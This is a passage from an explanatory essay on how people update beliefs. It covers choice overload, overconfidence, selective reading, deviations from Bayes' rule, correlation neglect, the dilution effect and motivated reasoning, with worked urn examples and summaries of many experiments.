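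Amelio explains this with memory states, each of which is one possible summary of everything a person has seen so far. In this model, finding the best of L sources takes L − 1 memory states. Choosing the first source that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon named satisficing, takes only one, however long the list is. A person with four memory states who looks for the best of three sources uses two and has two left for beliefs, such as "A is more likely" and "B is more likely". Someone who satisfices has three left and can add "both are equally likely". Longer lists and more careful searches should therefore both leave people with cruder beliefs.

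The results fit this prediction. After choosing from longer lists, participants gave probabilities further from what Bayes' rule required. With lists of the same length, they also did worse when they had picked a better source. Amelio puts the decline between the shortest and longest lists at about 7%, although the regressions imply between 3 and 5 points on a 100-point scale.

This decline may have another explanation, because the longer lists also contained more reliable sources. The best source was right at most 70% of the time in a list of 10, and up to 80% in a list of 40. A participant who starts at even odds and always moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires would reach 60% with a 70% source, ten points short, and 65% with an 80% source, fifteen points short. Consistent under-reaction would therefore look like worse updating after longer lists, even if nobody's memory was overloaded.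 The evidence that long lists make the best source harder to find is stronger than the evidence that they make people worse at updating on it.

Amelio checked the finding about choice by asking other participants to find the first source that met a stated standard. Their success rate did not fall as the lists grew, and if anything rose. So people could cope with a list of 40 sources unless they had to find the best one.

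This may help explain why studies of choice overload disagree. In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. When Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on choice overload in 2010, the average effect was close to zero, but individual results varied widely in both directions.

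In 2015 Alexander Chernev and colleagues argued that this average hid a pattern. In their analysis, extra options do harm when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, when people don't know what they want, or when they have to decide rather than just browse. Someone who came in for apricot jam can ignore the other 23 jars. The same probably applies to evidence. A doctor who wants to know one drug's dose can find it in a thousand-page manual, but would struggle to read the whole manual and name the best drug.

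### Confidence that outruns accuracy

Several experiments suggest that people often don't notice when they have taken in more information than they can use. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, some of them clinical psychologists and the rest students, a patient's case history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient and said how sure they were. Their accuracy was 26% after the first instalment and 28% after the last, when guessing would have given 20%. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

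Paul Slovic, another American psychologist, obtained a similar result with eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from the horses' records. *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, his 1973 talk to investment researchers, describes the study. Each handicapper looked through a list of 88 variables and chose the ones he would want if he could have only five, then 10, 20 and 40. He then predicted the results of past races with each amount of information.

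According to Collins's *Additional information*, an online guide to decision-making, the handicappers picked the winner of ten-horse races 17% of the time, whether they had five, ten or 40 variables. But their confidence rose as they got more information. With five variables they expected to be right 19% of the time, which was about accurate. They expected to be right 24% of the time with ten variables and more than 30% of the time with 40.

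Eight handicappers is a very small sample. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), a post on an investors' website, quotes Slovic's breakdown of the average. With more information, three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident.

Slovic also asked the handicappers to judge some races twice. The more variables they had, the more their second ranking of the horses differed from their first. This suggests that the extra variables were worse than useless, because a handicapper who ignored them would have ranked the horses as consistently as before.

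The extra variables added so little partly because each handicapper had already picked the five he thought most useful. Many of the rest must have repeated information from those five, since a horse that wins often also tends to have fast times and large winnings. Anyone who counts such facts as separate evidence makes the mistake Ann and Ben made when five friends told them about the same three balls.

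In studies by Tsai and colleagues, confidence also rose more than accuracy. In one of them, described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), experts on college football predicted the outcomes of games. The researchers hid the names of the schools, so the experts had to rely on the information they received and not on what they remembered about the teams.

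Extra information can make people less accurate even when they don't have too much to take in. *The illusion of knowledge*, by Hall, Ariss and Todorov, reports four experiments in which people predicted the results of professional basketball games. Everyone saw a few statistics, such as each team's win record and the half-time score, and half of them also saw the teams' names. The names made basketball fans more confident, but they made participants less accurate because they relied less on the statistics.

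Oehler, Horn and Wendt (2025), in *Information Illusion*, distinguish feeling informed from feeling confident. They asked 196 business students to forecast the prices of three stocks three months ahead, with cash prizes for the most accurate forecasts. For one stock, the students saw only a price chart and past returns. For another, they also saw figures from the company's accounts. For the third, they saw all of this plus details such as the number of employees and the location of the headquarters, and general remarks, such as that stock market demand can affect prices.

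The students rated how far they had all the information they needed, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average ratings were 4.04 for the stock with the least information, 5.19 for the next and 5.71 for the stock with the most. But the extra information, which Oehler and colleagues compare to a placebo, made no significant difference to the students' forecasts or their accuracy.

However, the students did not become more confident of winning. Their average estimate of their chance of winning nothing rose slightly, from 73% with the least information to 76% with the most. The range between the high and low prices they gave for each stock did not narrow significantly. Oehler and colleagues suggest that some students felt overwhelmed, or assumed that their rivals would make better use of the extra facts. Stock prices are also very hard to predict three months ahead, so we can't tell from the experiment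 whether the students would have overlooked useful information. But it does show that people can feel better informed without expecting to do better.

### Choosing what to read

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters decided what evidence people could see. In ordinary life people mostly decide for themselves, so it is hard to tell whether they resist unwelcome evidence or never look at it. Lin and Tung (2026), in *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update*, separated these possibilities with an experiment about COVID-19 vaccines in Taiwan.

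In November 2021, 1,066 people recruited through social media estimated how effective five vaccines were. They then ranked the vaccines by how much they wanted to read about each, and chose up to three to read about. Lin and Tung assigned the reports partly at random. Some people received the reports they had chosen, and others received reports on three randomly picked vaccines. Everyone then estimated the vaccines' effectiveness again. The main analyses cover 632 of these people.

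People preferred to read about vaccines that they already thought effective. This looks like confirmation bias, but Lin and Tung show that it can be a sensible way to save effort. Suppose Ann believes that vaccine A is 90% effective and plans to take it. She puts vaccine B at 85% and vaccine C at 50%. If she reads a report, her new estimate will be a weighted average of her old one and the report's:

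new estimate = (γ × old estimate + report) / (1 + γ)

Here γ (gamma) is the variance of the report's error divided by the variance of Ann's own belief, so it is large when she trusts the report much less than her existing opinion. If γ is 1, she ends up halfway between her existing opinion and the report's figure. A report on B would change her choice if it gave a figure above 95%. A report on C would have to give a figure above 130%, which is impossible, so there is no point in reading it.

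Ann can therefore ignore C without wanting to protect her low opinion of it, but that opinion may be wrong. If C is really 95% effective, she would need to read nine independent reports of this before C became her first choice. She never reads the first one because no single report could change her decision.

The model does not explain why people in Lin and Tung's study preferred to read about vaccines they already knew well. This preference remained after Lin and Tung adjusted for how effective people thought each vaccine was. Someone who wanted to reduce their uncertainty would more naturally read about unfamiliar vaccines.

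Reports that people had chosen also changed their estimates more than reports on vaccines outside their top three did. After adjusting for people's earlier beliefs and how far the report differed from those beliefs, Lin and Tung found that the chosen reports moved estimates of how well a vaccine prevents infection by about 3 points more, and estimates of how well it prevents hospitalisation by 4 to 5 points more. Without those adjustments, the difference was not statistically significant. The extra effect appeared only among people who had underestimated the vaccine, which Lin and Tung regard as a possible sign of motivated reasoning.

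Reports that people had not chosen still influenced them. Across all the reports they received, the further a report was from someone's previous estimate, the further that person moved toward it. This suggests that much of the problem is that people don't see the evidence. Lin and Tung conclude that publishing more data about an unfamiliar vaccine will achieve little by itself, and that governments may need to give people a reason to look at it.

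The participants were younger and more often female than the Taiwanese population, and 87% had received at least one vaccine dose. They had no financial incentive to report their beliefs accurately. The results may not hold for people firmly opposed to vaccination.

### When more information helps

Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) point out in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* that errors in estimating and forecasting often come from collecting and considering too little relevant information. The limit on how much evidence people can take in at once therefore does not mean that they generally do better with less.

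Extra evidence is most valuable when it is new. Someone who starts at even odds and guesses the urn from a single ball will be right 60% of the time. This rises to 68% with five balls, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. Each draw is independent of the others and as informative as the first. The handicappers' fortieth variable was not independent of the other 39, and they themselves considered it less useful than the first five.

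People can benefit from new evidence even under pressure. In Goette and colleagues' experiment, most of the students who should have changed their guess did so, including 63% of those whose numbers kept vanishing. In Taiwan, people who read a report on a vaccine raised their estimates of its effectiveness by an average of about 4 points against infection and 7 points against hospitalisation. They had started 13 and 25 points below the published figures, so most of these changes were in the right direction but fell well short of closing the gap.

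More information can even reduce overconfidence. In an experiment published in 1986, people predicted uncertain quantities and gave ranges that they thought were 90% likely to contain the answers. Their ranges were too narrow on average, as they usually are in such tests. But when people had more information, their predictions became more accurate and less extreme, and their ranges became wider, so they were less overconfident.

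The quality of a source matters as well as the number of sources. Among Amelio's participants, choosing the highest-ranked source in a list rather than the lowest raised the chance of a correct guess by about 12 percentage points, even though those who chose better sources departed further from Bayes' rule. Lengthening the list from 10 sources to 40 brought no significant improvement, although the longer lists contained better sources.

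## How far people move on each piece of evidence

Even if Ann notices a red ball and has room for it in working memory, she still has to decide how much it counts. Under Bayes' rule, she should move from 50% to 60%. Since the 1960s, psychologists and later economists have tested whether people move as far as the rule requires, usually with urns, decks of cards or bags of poker chips.

### Comparing people with Bayes' rule

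In 1966 the American psychologists Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards asked people to revise their beliefs after each draw in sequences of 20. The researchers revealed the right answer after each sequence. By the fourth sequence people's beliefs were closer to Bayes' rule, but still not extreme enough. Edwards later gave a simple example of the same error. One of two urns contains 70% red chips and the other 70% blue. Someone draws a dozen chips from one urn and gets eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that the urn is mostly red at 70% or 80%, but the correct figure is 97%.

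A cautious answer can have two causes, because people may give too little weight to the new evidence or to what they believed before. The economist David Grether introduced a regression that separates them:

posterior log-odds = a × prior log-odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has an a and a b of 1. A person whose b is below 1 underreacts to new evidence, and a person whose a is below 1 gives their earlier belief too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Economists usually run this regression with natural logarithms, which are 2.3 times as large as base-10 logarithms, so a red ball adds 0.405 instead of 0.176.

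*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) illustrates the two errors with an experiment that the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky published in 1992. Participants considered a coin that lands heads on either 60% or 40% of spins. They learned how likely the coin was to favor heads, and then the results of ten spins.

| Starting probability | Heads in ten spins | Median answer | Bayes' rule |
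|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 9 | 90% | 96% |
| 90% | 5 | 60% | 90% |
| 90% | 6 | 70% | 95% |
| 90% | 7 | 85% | 98% |

The first two rows start at even odds, where the prior log-odds are zero, so a has no effect and the shortfall must come from b. Five heads in ten spins is no evidence either way, so the fall from 90% to 60% must come from a. In the last two rows, people who started out 90% sure that the coin favours heads became less sure after seeing six or seven heads, even though those results support that belief.

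Benjamin and colleagues also report that b averaged 0.53 and a averaged 0.88 across eight experiments where people revised their beliefs repeatedly. Across 14 papers where people saw all the evidence at once, a was lower, at about 0.61. People can therefore underuse new evidence and old beliefs at the same time, and an experimenter who measures only one of these errors can mistake it for the other.

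Experience does not reliably eliminate base-rate neglect. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) found that it persisted in the laboratory even when participants received feedback that could have corrected it.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) quote a review of these experiments that calls underreaction "by far the dominant direction of bias". But they noticed that the experiments had rarely used weak evidence. When people saw a single draw, the urns were always at least 60% one colour.

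They ran the experiment online with 500 people and a much wider range of evidence. A computer picked a green or a purple deck at random and showed one card from it. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, with the more common suit making up anywhere from just over half to about 95% of the cards. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, so nobody could easily work out the exact answer. Participants almost always adjusted their estimates in the right direction. They treated very weak evidence as if it were more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as if it were about two-thirds as strong. The change from overreacting to underreacting came when about 64% of the deck was one suit.

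The economists fitted a curve to the results in which perceived strength is 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is the true log likelihood ratio. For a 60% urn like Ann's, the perceived strength is within a tenth of the value from Bayes' rule. After a card from a 95% deck, the curve implies that people will be about 88% sure. So b is not a fixed trait of a person, and the average of 0.53 partly reflects how strong the evidence in those experiments was.

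Augenblick and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because people know which way evidence points but only roughly how strong it is. A sensible person who is unsure of the strength will move their estimate toward a moderate value, which is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. Consistent with this explanation, the distortion was larger among people who gave more erratic answers, had less practice at the task, or did worse on a short test of reflective thinking.

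The economists found the same pattern when they asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth quarter, which are strong evidence.

No one knows the correct belief in betting and financial markets, so they used a property of Bayes' rule. If someone updates correctly, the square of the change in their belief equals, on average, the fall in their uncertainty, however complicated the evidence. When Ann at 50% sees a ball, she moves to 60% or 40%, and the square of that change is 0.01. Her uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p), falls from 0.25 to 0.24, which is also 0.01. In about 260,000 sporting events, and in 20 years of prices for options on American shares, beliefs moved too much when the outcome was far off and news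 about it was weak. Close to the outcome, beliefs moved the right amount or too little.

These results matter when one side of a question has a few strong pieces of evidence and the other has many weak ones. By Bayes' rule, it takes 74 cards from a 51% deck to cancel one card from a 95% deck. If people weigh each card separately, it takes only 27 on the fitted curve.

How far people move also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same information for two tasks. People underreacted when they inferred the underlying state, such as which urn was in use, and overreacted when they revised their forecasts of what would happen next.

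### Large samples

People also underreact more as samples grow. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Tversky described two decks, one with two-thirds of its cards marked A and the other with one-third. They asked separate groups about samples of different sizes, all of them containing two A cards for every B.

| Sample | Median answer | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 A, 2 B | 68% | 80% |
| 8 A, 4 B | 70% | 94% |
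| 40 A, 20 B | 70% | 99.9999% |

People judged by the proportion of A cards, but the strength of the evidence depends on the surplus of A over B. Later experiments found the same error in a less extreme form. If a sample doubles in size with the same mix, the log-odds should double, but on average people raise them by only about a third.

One explanation for underreaction is that people misjudge how much samples vary. In 1968 Cameron Peterson, Wesley DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 students to estimate how often each possible result would occur in samples of up to eight draws. The students overestimated how often lopsided results occur, especially in the larger samples. Their updating mostly matched what Bayes' rule would give someone with those expectations. But this explanation cannot account for why people underreact to a single ball, since anyone who knows that 60% of the balls in an urn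 are red presumably expects to draw a red one 60% of the time.

Distrust can explain that case. In *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026), a person applies Bayes' rule to a mixture of what the experimenter told them and what they suspect might be true instead. Suppose Ann half trusts the statement that the urns are 60% one colour, and otherwise thinks either colour is equally likely to be drawn. She will give a red ball a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. This is about half the correct amount on the log scale, so her b is about 0.5, although she has reasoned correctly from her doubts. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment in which 95% of participants behaved as though they were not fully confident in the stated odds. Limited memory is another possible cause of underreaction.

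### Errors that fade and errors that last

The two coefficients have very different consequences in the long run. If only b is wrong, Ann still adds up all the evidence but gives each piece too little weight. With b at 0.53, she eventually reaches any given belief, but it takes her nearly twice as many draws.

If a is below 1 and she applies it after every ball, she discounts all her earlier evidence each time. Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 1. The latest ball counts in full, the one before it counts 90%, the one before that 81%, and a ball from 22 draws ago about a tenth. However many balls she draws, the weights never add up to more than 10, so she never has more evidence than ten balls counted in full would give her.

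In a mostly red urn, each draw adds 0.081 to her log-odds on average. Her average log-odds stop rising when the tenth that she discards equals what she gains:

average log-odds = 0.081 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.81

This corresponds to a belief of about 69%. The table shows the beliefs that match the average log-odds of people who start at even odds.

| a | b | After 10 draws | After 100 draws | After 10,000 draws |
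|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 99.97% | practically 100% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 61% | 98.7% | practically 100% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 63% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.88 | 0.53 | 56% | 59% | 59% |

Ann's belief doesn't stay at 69% but keeps rising and falling with the latest few balls. Nearly one time in five, she thinks the urn is more likely to be mostly blue. Even an endless run of red balls would raise her belief that it is mostly red only to 98.3%.

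This error helps people agree. If Ann and Ben start at 80% and 20% and both have an a of 0.9, the distance between their log-odds shrinks by a tenth with every ball, whereas it would never shrink if they followed Bayes' rule. They soon hold almost the same belief, but neither ever settles on the truth.

The ceiling matters most when each piece of evidence is weak and people need to accumulate a lot of it. If the urns were 80% one colour, the same discounting would let the average log-odds reach 8.3, a probability of 99.98%.

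Benjamin and colleagues describe how people who do not know that they reason this way may keep paying for tests, expecting to become sure after a few more, but never become sure enough to act. Cheaper tests can leave them worse off, because they may then be tempted to start.

The ceiling exists only if people treat their latest conclusion as the prior for the next piece of evidence. If Ann instead reweighed all the balls together each time, she would discount only her original opinion. The evidence is thin but favours the first account. In 2004 Kraemer and Weber showed people 13 signals for one hypothesis and 12 for the other, either as one sample or as two separate batches. People formed different beliefs depending on the presentation, which would not happen if they always pooled everything they had seen.

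Several experiments also found that people give more weight to the latest signals than to those in the middle, as an a below 1 predicts. Others found that people give the earliest signals extra weight too, which an a below 1 does not predict. The 69% figure is therefore an extrapolation from short experiments, based on a simple rule, and real people probably discard old evidence less evenly than that rule implies.

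Overreaction can also do lasting harm, depending on its form. *Non-Bayesian Learning* (Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, 2010) proves that people who move too far in probability may end up with wrong forecasts for good, while those who underreact eventually forecast accurately. Someone who instead exaggerates the evidence on the log scale, with a b of 2, still finds the right urn.

Suppose that an urn is mostly red, but a run of unlucky draws has left Ben only 1% sure of it. Suppose also that he always moves twice as many percentage points as Bayes' rule requires. A red ball should take him to about 1.5%, so he goes to 2%. A blue ball should take him to 0.67%, so he goes to 0.34%. Each red ball therefore roughly doubles his belief, and each blue ball cuts it to about a third. Five draws usually bring three red balls and two blue, which together multiply his belief by about 8/9. His belief in the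 truth therefore tends to shrink toward zero, even though the evidence favours it.

Underreaction can be an advantage when none of the hypotheses is true. When Ann considered only urns with 60% or 40% red balls but the real one had 55%, Bayes' rule left her predicting 60% for ever. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, consider a person who moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer, and a smaller part as evidence accumulates, though never so small that learning stops. They prove that this person's forecasts approach the best that any mixture of the hypotheses can give. In Ann's example, the person would settle on a 75% probability for the 60% urn and 25% for the 40% urn, and so correctly forecast a 55% chance of red without having worked out what is in the urn.

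### Counting one source many times

Besides misjudging the weight of a single piece of evidence, people can miscount how many pieces they have. In correlation neglect, they treat repeats of one source as independent evidence, as Ann and Ben did with their five friends' reports.

Suppose Ann starts at even odds and reads about one red ball on 20 news sites, all of which took the story from the same witness. Together, the reports justify a belief of 60%. If she counts them as 20 balls, she becomes 99.97% sure, as sure as she would be after 100 real draws with 60 red. Because a single ball points to the wrong urn 40% of the time, four in ten people in Ann's position would be almost certain of the wrong urn.

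The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested for this error in an experiment published in 2019. Participants had to estimate an unknown number, and four computers each produced an independent signal of it. One group saw all four signals. Another group saw computer A's signal and the reports of three intermediaries, each of whom had averaged A's signal with that of one other computer. Participants in this second group knew how the reports were made and could recover the missing signals with simple arithmetic.

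Suppose A's signal is 200 and the other three are 100. The average of the four is 125. The second group would see 200, 150, 150 and 150, and anyone who averaged these would answer 162.5, giving A's signal five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

Many participants made this mistake, while others corrected for the overlap almost fully. Most of them could do the arithmetic, so the difficulty was noticing that they needed to. When Enke and Zimmermann drew attention to the separate signals behind the reports, people's estimates improved considerably.

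The same problem can arise when an expert gets a second opinion. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites a study of radiologists who received advice from an AI system about X-rays. The AI and the radiologists read the same images, and a model fitted the radiologists' beliefs better if it assumed that they ignored the resulting overlap between the two readings.

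If every ball is repeated equally often, correlation neglect makes people overconfident but still leads them to the right urn. Uneven repetition can make them choose the wrong one. Suppose 60% of the balls in an urn are blue and the rest are red, and people hear about each red ball twice and each blue ball once. A hundred draws produce about 80 reports of red and 60 of blue, so anyone who counts each report as a separate draw will become more and more certain of the wrong urn. The economists Bohren and Hauser list correlation neglect among the mistakes that can make beliefs converge on a falsehood.

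### Irrelevant details

People sometimes change their minds in response to details that are not evidence. In the early 1980s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Henry Zukier showed that irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones. They called this the dilution effect. In one study, people predicted high grades for a student who spent many hours a week studying, but their predictions were less extreme if they also learned details such as how many siblings the student had.

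This is not clearly a mistake, because in ordinary conversation people mention things for a reason, so a listener may fairly assume that the siblings are relevant. Experiments with urns avoid this problem, because the experimenter can state that a white ball is equally likely to come from either urn. Using urns, Troutman and Shanteau found in 1977 that such neutral evidence pulled people's beliefs toward even odds, but LaBella and Koehler found in 2004 that people largely ignored it.

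In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) compared an urn task with a story. Their 379 participants in Siena had ten rounds to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Each round gave them a clue, which named the real thief with probability 45%, the other suspect with probability 30%, and neither with probability 25%. A clue that named a suspect therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as Ann's red ball. A clue that named neither had a ratio of 1, and participants knew it was equally likely whoever was guilty.

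A second group solved the same problem with coloured and white balls. A third group had the detective story, but instead of an irrelevant clue they saw a message saying there was no new information.

| | Story with irrelevant clues | Urn with white balls | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their belief after a neutral signal | 76% | 64% | 62% |
| Average change, in percentage points | 14 | 10 | 5 |
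| People who best fit a rule of resetting to 50% | 37% | 22% | 9% |

Many people went all the way back to exactly 50%, sometimes from beliefs that strongly favoured one suspect. In the regression, their a was zero for that round. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the screen listed all the earlier clues. Asking people for their belief again was not enough to cause a reset, since resets were rare among those who read that there was no new information.

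Some participants may have answered 50% to avoid risk, since that answer earned the same amount whoever was guilty. But when a useful clue followed a reset, the story group's answers were about 19 points from what their earlier belief implied, and only about 4 points from what a fresh start at 50% implied. They seem to have discarded the earlier evidence, although this doesn't prove that they had stopped believing it.

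Albertazzi and colleagues simulated the effect of such resets over a longer investigation, assuming that people otherwise follow Bayes' rule. Without resets, the median number of clues needed to become 95% sure of one suspect was 40. It was 42 with the reset rate of the "no information" group, 61 with that of the urn group and 74 with that of the group who read irrelevant clues. Someone who wants to stop others reaching a conclusion could therefore slow them down with irrelevant details that would pass a fact-check because they are true.

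### People who do not move at all

In several experiments, between a third and a half of participants did not change their belief at all after a given signal, so an average b of 0.53 doesn't mean that a typical person moves about half as far as they should. In most of these studies, researchers still found underreaction after leaving those cases out. In the Siena experiment, people ignored about 15% of the clues that named a suspect.

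Whether people change their beliefs seems to depend on whether the evidence agrees with what they already think. Kovach and colleagues showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Participants then received an AI assistant's judgment that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and could revise their answers. Each participant completed 160 rounds, and the study collected 60,252 pairs of before-and-after beliefs.

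People moved an average of 7 percentage points toward the AI's recommendation. They moved most when it contradicted a strong opinion. When it agreed with them, they hardly moved once they were past a threshold, which the economists estimate at 62% for "over 21" and 31% for "under 21". Telling participants how accurate the AI was did not change this pattern. Only 47% of participants individually passed the test for having such a threshold.

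Someone who is 62% sure that a person is over 21 should become surer when a reasonably reliable recommendation agrees. If that recommendation is twice as likely for a person over 21 as for a person under 21, Bayes' rule gives 77%. Many participants apparently treated "more likely over 21" as something they already believed, so they saw no reason to change their estimate. Kovach and colleagues gave only one recommendation for each face, so they did not test what happens when several sources agree. But if people respond to each new source in the same way, they will stay near 62% however many independent sources confirm their view, the opposite of Ann's mistake with her 20 news sites.

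## Reasoning toward a preferred conclusion

Most of the errors described so far don't depend on what people want. Someone who discounts old evidence does so whether or not it was welcome. But suppose Ann has bet a week's wages on the mostly red urn. She hopes each ball will be red, and this may affect how she treats the blue ones as evidence. Psychologists have found such motivated reasoning surprisingly hard to prove, because people who want different things usually also start with different beliefs.

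### How far a wish can take someone

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) set out the account that most later researchers have used. Kunda argues that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want, and accept that conclusion only if the case would persuade a neutral observer. They have some freedom in building it because they search only part of their memory. A student who hopes to do well may recall her past successes and think her forecast is objective, without noticing that her failures could have supported the opposite one.

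In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith got people to tell someone that a dull task had been a lot of fun. These people later rated the task higher than people who hadn't praised it (1.35 compared with −0.45, on a scale from −5 to 5), presumably because they didn't want to think of themselves as liars. But their rating was still only slightly positive, because they remembered the task too well to convince themselves that it was more than tolerable.

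People can build a case for a preferred conclusion by judging unwelcome evidence more strictly. In an experiment that Kunda ran with B. R. Sherman, people read about a study that linked caffeine to the progress of a serious disease. The finding threatened heavy coffee drinkers who read that caffeine made the disease worse, and light drinkers who read that caffeine slowed it. Both groups listed fewer strengths in the study's methods than readers whom the finding did not threaten. The threatened readers could still tell the study's stronger features from its weaker ones, but they rated all of them slightly lower.

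People can also stop looking once they have the answer they want. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked students to test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency with a paper strip that, unknown to them, never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who faced bad news took longer to accept the result, and more of them repeated the test.

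A third way people reach a preferred conclusion is by recalling memories that support it. Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong led some students to think that introverts do better in life and others to think that extraverts do. When asked to recall their own behaviour, students who had heard introversion praised came up with more introverted memories, and did so sooner, than the other students. Extraverts still considered themselves more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had heard praised.

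Ben became certain of the wrong urn when he forgot half of the blue balls, and finding excuses to dismiss blue balls can do the same harm. If the urn is 60% blue and Ann dismisses one blue ball in three but accepts every red one, a hundred draws leave her with about 40 of each, and she learns nothing, however long she watches. If she dismisses more than that, she too becomes certain of the wrong urn. But if the urn were 80% blue, she would have to dismiss three blue balls in four before she stopped learning. If Kunda is right that people need a plausible excuse each time, strong evidence should usually persuade them, though weak evidence often won't.

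### Arguing with the other side

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, the political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006) studied how 262 students at Stony Brook University handled arguments from real parties and lobby groups about gun control and affirmative action. They told the students to be even-handed and warned them that they would have to explain the issue to others.

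In one task, the students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with its source. The most politically knowledgeable third of them chose arguments from their own side 70% to 75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of stricter gun laws typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

In another task, each student rated eight arguments about one of the two issues, four for each side. Students generally thought the arguments they agreed with were stronger, although the two sides' arguments had received about equal ratings overall. Knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions also spent four to seven seconds (25% to 50%) longer on each argument they disagreed with. In the second experiment, students wrote down their thoughts. They had more thoughts about arguments they disagreed with than about those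 they agreed with, and nearly all of the thoughts about arguments they disagreed with were attacks on the argument.

The students who knew least showed little of this bias. Taber and Lodge think this was because these students lacked both the motive and the facts to defend an opinion, rather than because they were fairer.

After rating the arguments about affirmative action, the most knowledgeable students held views about 27% more extreme than before. This result comes from roughly 40 people, and the matching result for gun control met only a loose standard of statistical significance. The evidence that students judged the arguments unequally is much stronger than the evidence that this made their views more extreme.

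### Are better reasoners more partisan?

If knowledge gives people ammunition, skill with numbers might do the same. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this with a data table that is easy to misread. An example in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* shows the problem:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
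|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The last column, which people have to work out for themselves, shows that crime was less likely to rise in cities with gun control. Someone in a hurry sees that 223 is far more than 75, or more than 107, and concludes that gun control increases crime.

Kahan and colleagues showed Americans a table of this kind about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. They swapped the column headings for some people, so that a hasty reader would conclude that the ban reduced crime when the right answer was that it increased crime. Others saw the same numbers as results for a skin cream. Everyone also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. Across all versions, 59% of people misread the table, which is worse than guessing.

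People who scored higher on the numeracy test did better on the skin cream problem, and politics made no difference. On the gun ban problem, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. The next table gives estimates from the model that Kahan and his co-authors fitted. It shows how many percentage points more likely a person was to be right with seven correct answers on the numeracy test than with three.

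| | Right answer welcome | Right answer unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |

The figures in the last column could easily be due to chance. The gap between people who welcomed the right answer and people who didn't was 45 points among the more numerate and 25 among the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues suggest that numerate people stopped at the hasty answer if they liked it, and did the harder calculation only if they didn't. The researchers consider this rational in a narrow sense, because one person's opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on crime, but that person could lose friends over the wrong opinion.

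The finding became famous because it implied that teaching people to reason better could make political disputes worse. But the difference between the two gaps, 20 points, had a margin of error of 16. When Kahan and Peters repeated the study themselves, they got the same result. Other researchers mostly did not. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent team that replicated it, in Australia, six that failed and three with mixed results. Even the count is open to dispute, since Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, describe as a failure a preregistered replication that Stagnaro and colleagues list as mixed. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect the data, so that they can't choose whichever analysis gives the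 best result.)

Kahan had argued that the failures might reflect small, untypical samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore preregistered a replication with 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel. One of the original researchers had confirmed that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them just as much when the answer didn't suit their politics. On gun control, the original topic, politics made a 19-point difference among the less numerate half and a 2-point difference among the more numerate half, the reverse of what Kahan and colleagues had found.

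Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, gave 3,050 Americans a similar table about mask mandates and COVID-19 cases. Among the roughly 1,000 who were not paid for a correct answer, the political bias was 4 points for the less numerate and 15 points for the more numerate. This difference was in the same direction as Kahan's but was not statistically significant. It was significant among those who were paid, so the study is a less clear failure to replicate than the count suggests.

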